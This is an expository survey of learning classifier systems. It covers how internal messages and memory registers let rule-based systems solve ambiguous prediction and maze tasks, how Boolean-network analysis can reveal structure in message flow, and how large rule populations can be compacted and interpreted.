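Robertson and Riolo (1988), in *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems*, studied a small task that requires such a message. The program receives one letter of a repeating sequence at a time and has to predict the next. In the sequence yhwh, the letter after y or w is always h. The letter after h is w if the h followed a y, and y if it followed a w.

A system that responds only to the current letter can average at most 75% correct. Half of the letters it sees are y or w, and it can be right every time after those. The other half are h, after which the correct answer alternates between w and y, so any prediction based on h alone is right half the time. The maximum is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

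Three rules are enough to remove the uncertainty after h:

- IF the letter is y, THEN post "remember y".
- IF the letter is h and "remember y" is on the message list, THEN predict w.
- IF the letter is h and "remember y" is not on the list, THEN predict y.

Together with rules that predict h after y and w, they give the right answer at every step.

| Letter in view | Internal message on the list | Prediction |
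|---|---|---|
| y | None | h |
| h | "remember y" | w |
| w | None | h |
| h | None | y |

A message lasts one cycle, which is just long enough here. It arrives when the first h is in view and is gone by the time the second h appears.

"Remember y" is an observer's translation of a string of bits. "Expect w" would be just as good, because w always follows yh in this sequence. An observer could tell which translation fits better only by using a different sequence, in which yh sometimes led to another letter.

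Robertson and Riolo's system averaged 62.4% without a special operator for linking rules and 88.5% with one. The lower score is no evidence of memory, since a system without memory could do better. Continual learning may partly explain the low score. A system that repeats its last answer to h if it was right and switches if it was wrong would soon be wrong after every h, because the correct answer alternates. Its overall score would then fall to 50%.

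The score of 88.5% is above the ceiling. Even if the system made no mistakes after y and w, it must have answered correctly after h at least about 77% of the time. Robertson and Riolo also inspected the rules and found coupled ones in eight of ten runs. If the average covers those ten runs, and the two without coupled rules scored no more than 75%, the other eight averaged at least about 92%.

The inspection matters because the ceiling applies to systems whose rules and strengths stay fixed. A learning system changes its strengths after each prediction, so they hold some information about what just happened. A system that switched its answer to h after every success would get the whole sequence right without posting any messages. The bucket brigade makes this unlikely, because success usually strengthens a rule, but an observer can't rule it out from the score alone.

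### Why the linked rules needed help

The rule that posts "remember y" never makes a prediction, so it never receives a reward directly. It gains strength only from the bid of the rule that responds to its message. If no such rule exists yet, it loses strength every time it wins. The responding rule is also useless alone, because its condition can't match until some rule posts the message. The genetic algorithm therefore has to produce both rules at about the same time, and the message has to match the condition. If the condition fixes six bits, a random message has only a 1 in 64 chance of matching it.

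Even a complete pair of rules starts at a disadvantage. Suppose each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, a correct prediction earns 100, and the responding rule wins whenever it matches. The table compares the rule that posts "remember y" with the rule that predicts h when y is in view.

| Times through the sequence | Strength of "IF y, predict h" | Strength of "IF y, post 'remember y'" |
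|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 190 | 100 |
| 2 | 271 | 109 |
| 3 | 344 | 125 |
| 5 | 469 | 173 |

Both strengths would eventually approach 1,000. But the predicting rule and the memory rule match at the same moment, and if there is room for only one message, the predicting rule soon posts its message every time. The memory rule then posts nothing, the responding rule has nothing to match, and neither receives any more income.

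Robertson and Riolo made two additions that help with these problems. The linking operator creates coupled rules directly, so the system doesn't have to wait for both rules to arise by chance. They also reserved part of the message list, which kept the predicting rules from crowding out the internal messages. Chains of rules appeared in eight runs with the reserved space and in only three without it. If there were again ten runs without it, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the reserved space probably helped, but this isn't certain.

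The system only partly succeeded on a longer sequence, mississi. A system that responds only to the current letter can predict at most 62.5% of the letters correctly, and one that also remembers the previous letter can reach 87.5%. The remaining difficulty is the i after ss, which occurs twice in each repetition and is followed by s the first time and m the second. The three letters before it are iss both times, so the system needs information that is four letters old. A message posted at m would reach the right i only if other rules reposted it three times, and each of those rules would receive credit only after it had passed back through the chain.

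Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, quote Wilson and Goldberg's 1989 explanation of why early rules in a chain are weak. Each step involves some chance, so a sequence that begins with an early rule is less likely to reach the reward than one that begins later. Later rules also receive credit more often because they can belong to many sequences, and more repetition doesn't solve either problem.

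Muruzabal's definition of emergence requires that nobody explicitly tell the system how to build the structure. In the yhwh task, the content of the memory meets this definition more clearly than the coupling of rules does. Robertson and Riolo gave the system a way of coupling rules and a protected place for the messages, so they partly determined the form of the solution, but nobody told the system which letter to remember. A message posted at w would have worked as well as one posted at y, with the two predictions after h exchanged. If some runs settled on y and others on w, that would be good evidence that the choice was the system's own.

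### Features and tags

Remembering a letter takes one arbitrary message. Concepts such as "ball" also have to be related to one another. In their 1988 article, Belew and Forrest compared two ways of encoding such concepts, using a red rubber ball as their example.

In feature detection, each bit records whether an object has some property. Suppose three bits stand for red, rubber and ball. A red rubber ball produces the message 111, and the condition ##1 matches every ball. If a rule with this condition predicts that the object will roll, the prediction also applies to the red rubber ball. The more specific concept inherits the predictions made for the general one, without a rule stating that red rubber balls are balls.

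In tagging, each concept has an arbitrary code. The code for "ball" might be 0110 and the code for "red rubber ball" 1011. These codes don't indicate that a red rubber ball is a ball, so inheritance needs an extra rule: IF 1011 is on the message list, THEN post 0110. Rules about balls can then respond.

Feature detection takes fewer resources, but it provides no message that stands for the general concept. The condition ##1 matches every ball because it leaves two bits open, whereas a message must specify every bit. A rule therefore cannot post a message that means only "a ball". It must post 001, 011, 101 or 111, each of which describes a ball of a particular colour and material.

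This matters when one rule has to make the others search for a ball that is out of view, but not when a ball is in view, because the senses then supply the message. The message 111 would start a search for a red rubber ball, and 001 for a ball that is neither red nor rubber. With a tag, the rule can post 0110 without specifying the ball's other properties.

Belew and Forrest reported that nobody had yet seen tags for inheritance emerge through learning. Such tags are unlikely to emerge because the rule that links 1011 to 0110, like the rule that posts "remember y", earns no reward directly. It also has to compete with conditions such as ##1, which provide inheritance without a linking rule as long as the object is present. Tags later fell out of use almost entirely. Bull wrote in 2014 that tags and default hierarchies "do not feature in modern LCS", with one exception.

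### One bit of memory

Wilson's ZCS of 1994, a deliberately minimal classifier system, had no message list. Wilson suggested giving it a memory by adding a register, a fixed row of bits that keep their values until a rule changes them. Each rule gets a second condition, which matches the register, and a second action, in which 0 or 1 sets a bit and # leaves it unchanged. Unlike messages, stored bits don't need reposting and don't compete for space.

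Cliff and Ross built this system and tested it on simulated animals that search for food and see only the eight cells around them. In a small maze called woods101, two cells look identical, but the animal should go south-west from the right-hand one and south-east from the left-hand one. With 400 rules and a one-bit register, which the program reset to 0 at the start of every trial, the system learned to reach the food by nearly the shortest route.

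Cliff and Ross also recorded the most likely path from each starting cell and the bit's value at each step. An animal that starts on the right sets the bit to 1 on its way to the right-hand ambiguous cell, while an animal that starts on the left reaches the left-hand ambiguous cell with the bit at 0. These paths suggest, but do not prove, that 1 means "on the right".

The recorded paths don't quite support that translation. If the animal starts in the right-hand ambiguous cell, the bit is still 0, and the animal moves away from the food as if it were in the left-hand cell. It sets the bit to 1 in the next cell, which looks different, then returns and takes the correct route, so the trip takes four moves instead of two. On some paths, the bit is also briefly 1 on the left side, in a cell where the view alone is enough to choose a move. The bit distinguishes left from right when the animal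 enters an ambiguous cell, but elsewhere its value may mean nothing. Cliff and Ross agreed with an earlier warning that "memory" and "representation" are often subjective labels, and that "internal state" is more neutral.

Without the register, the system chose between the two moves with almost equal probability in both ambiguous cells. It performed worse than with the register but far better than an animal that wandered at random. The relevant baseline for a claim about memory is therefore the best performance possible without memory, as in the letter task.

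A second maze, woods102, contains four cells that look alike but need four different moves, as well as another pair of matching cells. Two bits can distinguish four cases, and a system with a two-bit register learned efficient routes. With a one-bit register, the animal took long detours so that it always approached the food from the east if it had started in the southern half, and from the west if it had started in the northern half. One path took ten steps, including one that left the animal in the same cell while the bit changed. The detours reduced the number of cases that its memory had to distinguish, so an observer would be wrong to assume that the system had a separate internal code for each ambiguous cell.

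### Sudden collapses

Performance in these mazes sometimes fell suddenly to nearly the level of an untrained system, even when the register was large enough. Cliff and Ross checked whether the memory caused these drops by removing it and testing ZCS in a single winding corridor where every cell looked different and only one move led towards the food.

The collapses continued and grew worse as the corridor got longer. Average performance was stable with six cells and dropped temporarily with nine. With more than 11 cells, the worst averages were below those of random movement. Adding memory made the results significantly worse.

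Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to rules that were too general. Rules for cells near the food gain strength quickly and produce many offspring, some of which have too many #s. In the corridor, for example, a rule with four #s in the wrong places matches both the second cell from the food and the seventh, although the animal should go south from one and north from the other. Because ZCS doesn't penalize this inconsistency, the strength the rule gains in the second cell lets it outbid the weaker, correct rules in the seventh.

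Another difficulty is that the number of possible actions grows rapidly with the size of the register. With b bits there are 3^b possible internal actions, since a rule can set each bit to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. Each can be paired with any of nine external actions (eight moves and staying put), giving 81 combinations for two bits and 59,049 for eight. A starting population of 400 rules could contain fewer than 1% of the combinations for eight bits. For this reason, Cliff and Ross doubted that the method would work with much more memory.

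### Memory in XCS

XCS penalises inconsistent rules, so it offered a way to avoid one cause of the collapses. Pier Luca Lanzi added Wilson's register to it in 1998. Zang, Li and Wang recount in *Learning classifier systems with memory condition to solve non-Markov problems* (2012) that this system found the best routes in simple mazes with two or four ambiguous positions, but could fail in a harder one, Maze7.

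*Toward optimal classifier system performance in non-Markov environments* (Lanzi, 2000) reports near-optimal results in harder mazes after two changes. The system still tried random moves, but it no longer set the register at random. The register also had more bits than it needed to tell the ambiguous positions apart.

Setting the register deterministically helps because a bit can stand for something only if the system sets it consistently. If a 1 sometimes follows one event and sometimes another, a rule that depends on the 1 receives inconsistent rewards, and XCS gives it low fitness. Random moves do less harm because their results are visible at the next step.

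The extra bits probably help by increasing the number of workable codes. With one bit, there are two ways to give two situations different values, and with two bits there are 12. Having more workable codes also makes the register harder to read, because separate runs may settle on different ones, and an observer can't rely on one run's translation to read the next.

Another approach stores past inputs unchanged. Pickering and Kovacs (2015) gave XCS a window containing its sensory inputs from a fixed number of previous steps, and this version greatly outperformed XCS without memory where different situations looked alike. In the yhwh task, a one-step window would keep the previous letter in view alongside the current one, so the task would require no internal sign.

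Zang and colleagues kept a list of recent inputs, along with the actions taken where necessary, and gave a small number of rules an extra condition that could match an entry in the list. Their system also tries to detect ambiguous inputs and prevents the extra conditions from relying on them, because remembering a place that looks like several others doesn't help establish the current location. In four sets of mazes, the system found the best routes or came close, which put it among the best classifier systems for such problems.

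These lists and windows are easier to interpret than a register because the designer has fixed what each entry means. An entry records what the senses showed at a certain time, whatever the rules do with it. The system still has to learn which entry matters and what to do about it, so it can form a category such as "this view, reached from the east". But unlike Robertson and Riolo's system, which invented its sign with the help of a linking operator, it uses a sign the designer supplied.

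Some systems commit to a sequence of actions instead of storing a sign. Zang and colleagues describe several that link rules so that one can act only after another. If a sequence starts before an ambiguous place and ends beyond it, the system never has to choose an action there. It behaves as if it remembered where it came from, although it records only its position in the sequence.

### Signs of what has not happened yet

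An internal message can also stand for a future event. Riolo's 1991 system used tags to separate messages about the real situation from messages about predicted ones. Suppose a simulated animal has food to its left. One rule might post "food ahead" with a tag that marks it as the predicted result of turning left, and another might respond to this message by predicting "eating". The system can then follow a chain of consequences before it moves. Without the tag, it might try to eat food it had only predicted.

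Riolo's system could explore an environment without reward and use what it had learned once a reward appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning and have studied it in rats that explore mazes before finding food there. This behavior is good evidence of an internal model, because no reward could have taught the system the right choices during exploration. However, Riolo built the distinction between real and predicted messages into the system, which did not learn it on its own.

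Anticipatory classifier systems, such as Stolzmann's, include a prediction of the next state in each rule. Butz and Hoffmann's *Anticipations control behavior* (2002) contrasts this kind of learning, which allows planning as well as reacting, with pure stimulus-response learning. Bull's *On lookahead and latent learning in simple LCS* describes a simple anticipatory system that bases fitness on payoff instead of accuracy.

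The meaning of an anticipation is easier to check than the meaning of a register bit, because anticipations use the same code as the senses. An observer can compare an anticipation with the next input, and the system learns from the same comparison. But anticipation doesn't replace memory, because a rule whose condition contains only the letter h would have to predict either w or y, and would be wrong half the time.

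In *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Unold and Franczyk (2026) tested ACS2, the most studied system of this type, on a maze. They measured its knowledge of the maze as the percentage of possible moves for which it had a reliable rule that correctly predicted the next state. Plain ACS2 reached 85.40%, and a version that stored past experiences and learned again from eight of them after each step reached 99.95%.

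The two systems differed much less in behaviour. In test trials, plain ACS2 took an average of 5.61 steps to reach the goal, and the version with replay took 5.21. Someone watching only the routes would hardly have noticed that plain ACS2 lacked reliable predictions for about one move in seven. Unold and Franczyk could measure this gap in its predictions because they had the complete map of the maze, just as Booker had the templates for food and danger.

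The stored experiences in this version serve only for learning, and no rule can use them to choose a move. A third version came closer to giving rules a sign for something out of view by adding the goal to every input, so that a condition could refer to a place the animal could not currently see. When a trial failed, the program also treated some of the states the animal had reached as if they had been its goals, and learned from those.

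This version reached up to 99.91% knowledge of the maze, but its population grew to more than 3,000 rules, against a maximum of about 474 for plain ACS2. Many of the additional rules never became reliable. On a simulated frozen lake, where the animal often slips in an unintended direction, this version reached the real goal in 30 to 36 of 500 test trials, while plain ACS2 reached it in about 46 and ordinary replay in up to 63. Unold and Franczyk suspect that the system learned accidental outcomes as if they were the results of its actions. If the animal slips into a cell and the program then treats that cell as a goal, a rule may form that predicts a result the move rarely has.

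Most current work on memory in reinforcement learning uses neural networks. *ALER* (2026) compares a new memory design with seven other networks on tasks where the current input isn't enough to choose the right action. Six of the seven have some form of memory. One of these can write to and erase from an external store, which makes it the most similar to Holland's message list. The seventh has no memory and provides the same kind of baseline as the 75% ceiling. The study also examines where the new network stores a cue and how it uses what it reads from memory. To find this out in Robertson and Riolo's system, an observer could look for a rule that posts a message when y appears and another that needs the message to predict w.

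## Watching the flow of messages

Robertson and Riolo could look for a rule that stored the previous letter because they knew their task required one. Forrest and Miller wanted to detect internal structure without knowing beforehand what it would stand for. They proposed ignoring the meaning of messages and recording only which ones are on the message list in each cycle. This record reflects every part of the system, because the rules determine which messages can appear, the bucket brigade sets the strengths that determine which matching rules post messages, and the genetic algorithm determines which rules exist.

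### From rules to a network

To analyse the record, Forrest and Miller translated the classifier system into a Boolean network, a set of nodes that are each either on or off. At every step, a Boolean function (a combination of AND, OR and NOT) computes each node's new state from the current states of other nodes. Stuart Kauffman introduced randomly connected networks of this kind in 1969 as models of how genes switch one another on and off.

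In the translation, each possible message is a node, which is on when the message is on the list. The rules supply the functions that connect the nodes. A rule with one condition connects every message that matches the condition to the message the rule posts. If several messages can each cause the same message to be posted, because a condition contains a # or because several rules post that message, the function joins them with OR. A rule with two conditions joins them with AND, and a minus sign in front of a condition becomes NOT. As long as every matching rule can post its message, the nodes that are on at each step match the messages on the list exactly.

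### A system with three messages

Suppose messages have two bits and the rules use three of them: A (01), B (10) and C (11). There are three rules:

1. IF 01 is on the list, THEN post 10.
2. IF 10 is on the list, THEN post 01.
3. IF 01 and 10 are both on the list, THEN post 11.

Node A will therefore be on in the next cycle if B is on now, B will be on if A is on now, and C will be on if both A and B are on now. Three nodes have eight combinations of states, and the table shows what happens from each one when no messages arrive from the senses.

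| On the list now | On the list next | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The list stays empty |
| C | Nothing | The list stays empty |
| A | B | A and B alternate |
| B | A | A and B alternate |
| A and C | B | A and B alternate |
| B and C | A | A and B alternate |
| A and B | A, B and C | All three stay on |
| A, B and C | A, B and C | All three stay on |

Every starting point leads to one of three cycles: the empty list, the alternation of A and B, or the full list. Mathematicians call such a cycle an attractor. Its basin of attraction is the set of states that lead to it, including the states in the cycle itself. The alternation has a basin of four states, and the other two cycles have basins of two states each.

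A message from the senses can move the system from one basin to another. If the list is empty and the senses post A, the alternation starts and continues after the stimulus ends. If they post C, that message disappears after one cycle.

An observer can't draw up such a table for a realistic system. With ten-bit messages there are 1,024 nodes, and even a list limited to ten messages has more than 10²³ possible contents. In practice, the observer can instead start the network from many different states and record which states follow.

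### What the network might reveal

Forrest and Miller were especially interested in loops, because a chain of rules that feeds back into itself can keep a process going without further input. The alternation of A and B could record that something happened several cycles ago, or even serve as a clock. But none of the three rules converts the alternation into an action, so it is of no use to the system here. The table would look the same whether A stood for food, danger or the letter y. To find out what a loop represents, an observer has to examine the senses and actions that the analysis set aside.

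A region of the network can also freeze, meaning its nodes lock into one state whatever the rest of the network does. Adding the rule "IF 00 is on the list, THEN post 00" to the example would produce a frozen node, because the message 00 would stay on forever once it appeared. Such a message might record an important event, or it might be useless. In the yhwh task, a message that turned on at the first y and stayed on would be present at every later h, so it couldn't help tell one h from another.

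Forrest and Miller use basins to define sensitivity to noise. They call a system robust if it stays in the same basin after a small disturbance, and responsive if significantly different inputs send it to different attractors. In the example, the three cycles contain four states in all, and an observer can switch any of three nodes in each state. Switching A or B always changes the cycle that follows, while switching C never does, so eight of the 12 possible disturbances have a lasting effect. That effect is a strength if the switch happened because food appeared, but a weakness if a random error turned A on.

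Forrest and Miller also asked how many rules a system needs to sustain its own activity. They plotted self-sustaining activity for systems with up to 200 rules, in which either a third or half of the symbols were #s. A rough calculation shows why the number of rules and the proportion of #s both matter. With half #s, a random symbol in a condition matches a random bit three quarters of the time, so a random condition of ten symbols matches a random message with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%. With about 18 rules, each message therefore triggers one rule on average. With fewer, activity usually dies out, and with many more it tends to spread until the message list is full. If only a third of the symbols are #s, the probability drops to 1.7% and the threshold rises to about 58 rules.

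Forrest and Miller compare such sudden changes to phase transitions, like the freezing of water. The calculation uses random rules that have learned nothing, so self-sustaining activity alone is not evidence of learning. An observer has to show that a trained population has more of this activity, or a different kind of it, than an untrained population with the same number of rules and #s.

Mathematical results about random Boolean networks seem to offer a ready-made baseline. *Production System Rules as Protein Complexes from Genetic Regulatory Networks* (Bull, 2012) reports that networks with one input per node settle into cycles of one or a few states, those with more than three inputs per node have extremely long cycles, and formal analysis puts the transition between these behaviours at two. The transition occurs there because changing one input of a randomly chosen function changes its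 output half the time. If each node feeds two others, a disturbance therefore passes to one of them on average.

The random-network threshold of two connections per node doesn't carry over directly to classifier systems. According to *Classification of Discrete Dynamical Systems Based on Transients* (2021), random networks can be analyzed in general because both their connections and their functions are random. Rules with a single positive condition produce only OR functions. When few messages are on the list, turning one on nearly always turns on everything it is connected to, so the threshold is closer to one connection per node.

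### The letter-prediction result

Forrest and Miller also examined classifier systems that had learned to predict letters. In a preliminary analysis, the overall structure of the networks did not change significantly, even after considerable learning. In particular, their internal structure did not increase significantly. Forrest and Miller took this as a sign that the systems might not be using internal chains of reasoning, at least on this task.

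Robertson and Riolo's system did form coupled rules, but it had a special operator for linking them. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that chains rarely form in letter prediction unless the designer includes a mechanism for forming them.

However, a measure of overall structure could miss a small chain. In a population of 200 random rules with ten-bit messages and conditions that are about half #s, each message triggers about 11 rules, so there are roughly 2,250 links between rules by chance. The memory in the yhwh task needs only one useful link, from the rule that posts "remember y" to the rule that responds to it, which would add less than 0.05% to the total.

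Looking for loops would not help either, because the yhwh solution doesn't contain one. The letter y triggers "remember y", which triggers the prediction w, and the chain ends there. If the letters stopped arriving, all activity would stop within a few cycles. So a system could use an internal sign to predict the sequence perfectly without any self-sustaining activity.

Some letter sequences can be predicted without memory. In the repeating sequence abcd, each letter determines the next, so a system that formed chains to predict it would use more rules than it needed. The negative result is good evidence that learning did not reorganise the systems on a large scale, but weak evidence that no rule ever used another rule's message. The 1989 text is also an unfinished draft, with a placeholder for its abstract and only headings for its sections on the bucket brigade and Karnaugh maps (diagrams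 for simplifying Boolean functions).

### Competition between rules

The translation into a network is exact only if every matching rule can post. Competition between rules can change the attractors, although Forrest and Miller wrote that accommodating strengths would take "a slight modification". Suppose the message list in the example has room for only two messages and holds A and B. All three rules match, so one of them cannot post. If rule 3 is the weakest, A and B stay on the list, an outcome that does not appear in the table. If rule 1 is the weakest, the list becomes A and C, and the alternation begins.

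The next list therefore depends on the strengths as well as the current messages, and the strengths change every cycle. If the system draws the winners at random, the messages and strengths determine only the probability of each possible next list.

Under the bucket brigade, a loop can also survive indefinitely without contributing to any reward. While A and B alternate, rule 1 passes some of its strength to rule 2 for the message that triggered it, and in the next cycle rule 2 does the same for rule 1. Their combined strength never falls, so an observer can't take the loop's persistence as a sign that it is useful.

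One remedy is to tax every rule. *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism* (Farmer, 1990) includes such a tax in its equations to keep useless rules from accumulating. With a tax of 1% per cycle, the combined strength of the two rules would halve in about 69 cycles unless they received strength from outside the loop. Persistence is therefore better evidence of a rule's usefulness in a system with a tax than in one without.

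Farmer's paper compares classifier systems with neural networks, models of the immune system and networks of chemical reactions. (*Mapping Classifier Systems Into Neural Networks* proves that a classifier system can be translated into a neural network.) Farmer also treats messages as nodes and rules as connections, but he keeps the strengths. Each connection's weight is the rule's strength multiplied by its specificity, and each message can have an intensity instead of being just on or off.

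In this version, a rule with n #s in its condition represents 2ⁿ connections that all have the same weight, so the bucket brigade can't strengthen one without strengthening the rest. A single rule therefore treats a group of messages alike in the exact sense that, while the rule remains unchanged, experience with one message also affects the rule's response to the others.

### Rules that keep changing

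Farmer separates three kinds of change, which usually happen at different speeds. Messages change fastest, strengths more slowly, and the set of connections most slowly, as the genetic algorithm replaces rules. Forrest and Miller's network describes how messages change while strengths and connections stay fixed. Its attractors therefore depend on the strengths and connections at one moment, and they may disappear before the system reaches them.

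One mutation can remove both the alternation and the full list. If the first bit of rule 2's message changes from 0 to 1, the rule posts C instead of A. No rule then posts A, and the list is empty within three cycles from any starting point. Forrest and Miller suggested measuring such effects by comparing a network's behaviour before and after the genetic algorithm acts. They thought a mutation should be able to have a noticeable effect without disrupting everything the system was doing.

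They also recognised a difficulty with studying attractors. The usual method is to let a system run for a long time and ignore what it does on the way, but a learning system in a changing environment may never settle. The path towards an attractor would then be at least as interesting as the attractor. *Classification of Discrete Dynamical Systems Based on Transients* concentrates on that path, and its method also works on random Boolean networks.

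Compiani, Montanari and Serra (1990) studied rule strengths instead of messages in *Learning and Bucket Brigade Dynamics in Classifier Systems*. They left out the genetic algorithm and analysed how the strengths behave in the long run under the bucket brigade. Their system had to detect statistical patterns in periodic or fluctuating environments. When they also considered the genetic algorithm, they found that it turns individual rules into groups of equivalent ones, which can make the system behave randomly or destabilise correct solutions it has already found.

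Copying a good rule could do harm. Suppose a correct rule earns 50 each time it acts and bids a tenth of its strength, so its strength settles at 500 and its bid at 50. If five copies act together and share the 50, each settles at a strength of 100 and bids only 10. A wrong rule that bids 15 would lose to the original rule but could outbid every copy.

The Boolean network would show no sign of this problem, because adding an identical rule does not change any node's function. An observer who relied on the network alone would see a stable structure while the system was losing its ability to use that structure. Tracking the rules' strengths would reveal the danger, but not whether their messages formed a chain, so an observer needs both records.

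### Later uses of Boolean networks

Many later classifier systems, such as the purely reactive ZCS that Cliff and Ross started from, have no flow of messages to watch. An observer who translates their rules at any moment finds connections from inputs to actions, with nothing in between that could form a loop.

Boolean networks returned to the field as a way of making rules. Bull's 2012 system evolves a network and reads one rule from it at each step. Two nodes specify each symbol of the condition, which is 1 if both are on, 0 if both are off, and # otherwise. Other nodes give the rule's action. The system solved the six-bit multiplexer after about 20,000 rounds of search, using 20 rules, but a version that searched for the rules directly was about ten times faster.

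Once a network enters an attractor cycle, it only repeats rules it has already produced. Networks with few inputs per node, like the ones Bull used, typically reach such a cycle within 10 to 15 steps. Bull tried to prevent this by feeding a clock signal into five of the nodes. On the multiplexer, the networks then produced significantly more rules but did not find the solution any sooner. Bull could interpret the cycles easily because he had decided in advance which nodes would specify each part of a rule.

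*Discrete and fuzzy dynamical genetic programming in the XCSF learning classifier system* (2012) uses Boolean networks as rules. The program feeds an input into a rule's network, updates the nodes and takes the response from their states. An observer who knows the notation can tell which inputs 000### covers by reading it, but may have to run a network to find out which inputs it responds to.

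## Finding structure in large rule populations

In a system without a message list, an observer looking for learned categories can examine only the rules, and there are often thousands of them. In September 2026, Shiraishi and colleagues judged that a population of about 1,000 rules or more is too large to read directly as a list. Their own system, the Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier System (KACS), is larger than that. It builds a function of many variables from functions of one variable, each with its own small set of rules.

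Shiraishi and colleagues compare KACS and XCSF with published results for SupRB-ES, a version of SupRB that first searches for good rules and then selects a small set of them. The table gives the average number of rules and the mean squared error on new cases. A program that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1.

| Dataset | XCSF rules | Error | KACS rules | Error | SupRB-ES rules | Error |
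|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 1,898 | 0.07 | 1,927 | 0.06 | 5.5 | 0.07 |
| Energy for cooling | 2,985 | 0.08 | 1,014 | 0.06 | 20.1 | 0.04 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 4,422 | 0.09 | 3,564 | 0.21 | 38.8 | 0.31 |
| Concrete strength | 2,837 | 0.21 | 1,416 | 0.14 | 42.1 | 0.15 |
| Aerofoil noise | 2,000 | 0.32 | 1,434 | 0.14 | 43.3 | 0.15 |
| Protein structure | 3,001 | 0.74 | 1,405 | 0.74 | 45.7 | 0.63 |

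Despite its small size, SupRB-ES loses little or no accuracy on five of the six datasets, but on the Parkinson's data its error is more than three times that of XCSF. Heider obtained the SupRB-ES results in separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

A few rules are enough to predict the power plant's output, because the output is nearly a linear function of the inputs and each rule contains a linear formula. XCSF still kept about 1,900 rules, so the size of a population is a poor guide to how many distinctions the task requires.

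Even when KACS has many rules in total, an observer can inspect them in smaller groups. KACS divides its rules among 45 to 703 one-variable functions, with an average of 5 to 43 rules each, and the observer can plot any of these functions as a curve. But every prediction combines all the functions, and Shiraishi and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is easier to understand than an XCSF model.

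A short list of rules can also leave most decisions unexplained. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, found that the rules from two established methods, IDS and RIPPER, matched on average only 35% and 31% of the test cases over 12 datasets. A default answer decided the rest. Another method, DefragTrees, covered far more cases, but on seven datasets it produced rules with eight or more conditions.

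Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, distinguish models that a person can understand unaided from those that require aids such as charts or scores for each feature. They also repeat a warning that a complex model's good fit does not prove it has learned simple underlying rules. People need such aids to understand large rule populations, and the warning applies to these populations too.

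### Removing rules after training

Rule compaction reduces a trained population to a smaller set that behaves nearly the same. Wilson's original algorithm, for a version of XCS, has three stages:

1. It sorts the rules, for example by how many copies of each the population holds, and adds them to a new set one at a time until the set performs perfectly on the training data.
2. It removes the rules that brought no improvement when they joined.
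3. It picks the rule that matches the most training cases, sets those cases aside, and repeats this with the remaining cases until none are left.

Dixon, Corne and Oates published a faster method, CRA2, in 2003. For each training case, it looks at the rules that support the system's answer and marks the leading one, judged by predicted reward and fitness. It then deletes all unmarked rules. Tan, Moore and Urbanowicz later developed quicker methods for large medical datasets. These remove redundant rules and rules with little experience. Kharbat, Bull and Odeh, in *A New Compaction Algorithm for LCS Rules*, criticised earlier algorithms for their complexity, accuracy and usability, and for the size of the rule sets they left. They tested their own algorithm on breast cancer data.

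All these methods discard rules that training has not yet tested or has already replaced. They can also discard rules for rare dangers and accurate rules that duplicate others. If the system decides by vote, removing those duplicates may change its decisions.

Compaction does not always produce a readable list. Heider's compacted XCSF populations still averaged 1,923 rules for the power plant. For concrete strength the average was 482, with a standard deviation of 336, so the compacted size varied greatly from run to run.

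The order in which an algorithm considers the rules can also determine which ones survive. Suppose a system has to tell whether three bits are mixed or all alike. Six rules give the answer "mixed": 0#1, 01#, #10, 1#0, 10# and #01. Each matches two inputs, and each of the six mixed inputs matches two rules. (Two more rules, 000 and 111, give the answer "alike" and always survive.)

A simple compaction algorithm goes through the six rules in some order and deletes a rule if the remaining ones still cover all its inputs. The table shows three possible results.

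| Rules considered first | Rules left for "mixed" | Bits that occur together in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 01#, 1#0, #01 | 0#1, #10, 10# | Every pair once |
| 0#1, #10, 10# | 01#, 1#0, #01 | Every pair once |
| 0#1, 1#0 | 01#, #10, 10#, #01 | First and second twice, second and third twice, first and third never |

All three sets give the same answer for every input, but the first two have no rule in common. Given the input 011, an observer with the first set would say the system answered "mixed" because the first bit is 0 and the third is 1. An observer with the second set would say it did so because the first bit is 0 and the second is 1. Both rules matched this input in the original population.

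The third set is more misleading. The three bits play equal roles in the task and in the original six rules, but compaction left the second bit in all four rules and each of the other bits in only two. This makes the second bit look like the centre of the pattern.

Wilson's algorithm can sort rules by their number of copies, which depends partly on chance, so the order may change from run to run. Recent methods for selecting rules have the same weakness. For example, one of Antony and colleagues' algorithms picks arbitrarily among rules that cover the same number of cases.

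### Clusters, heat maps and networks

Another approach keeps the rules and looks for patterns among them. *LCS-DIVE* (Zhang, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) automated several such methods. It records only which features each rule fixes and which it ignores. In the six-bit multiplexer, 000###:0 and 001###:1 therefore have the same record, because both fix only the first three bits. The eight rules for right answers reduce to four patterns, one for each address.

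The program then groups similar rules by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each rule in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The result is a tree, which the observer can cut at any level. LCS-DIVE displays the rules in tree order as a heat map, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. In an ideal multiplexer population, the address bits form solid columns and each data bit forms a separate block.

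For a real population of rules on the 11-bit multiplexer, which has eight addresses, the program suggested 18 clusters. After compaction with CRA2, the patterns were much cleaner and the suggested number was closer to eight. The observer knows that compaction removed clutter here because the right structure is already known. The three-bit example shows that a cleaner picture alone would not establish this.

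LCS-DIVE also draws a network in which each feature is a node. A node's size shows how many rules fix that feature, and a link's thickness shows how many rules fix both features. An ideal set of 16 rules for the 11-bit multiplexer would link each pair of address bits 16 times, each address bit to each data bit twice, and no data bits to one another. Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar network, with strong links among the address bits and almost none between data bits.

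The network counts only pairs of bits, so different rule sets can produce the same drawing. The six rules for "mixed" produce a triangle of equally thick links, although none of them fixes all three bits. A single rule that fixed all three would also produce a triangle.

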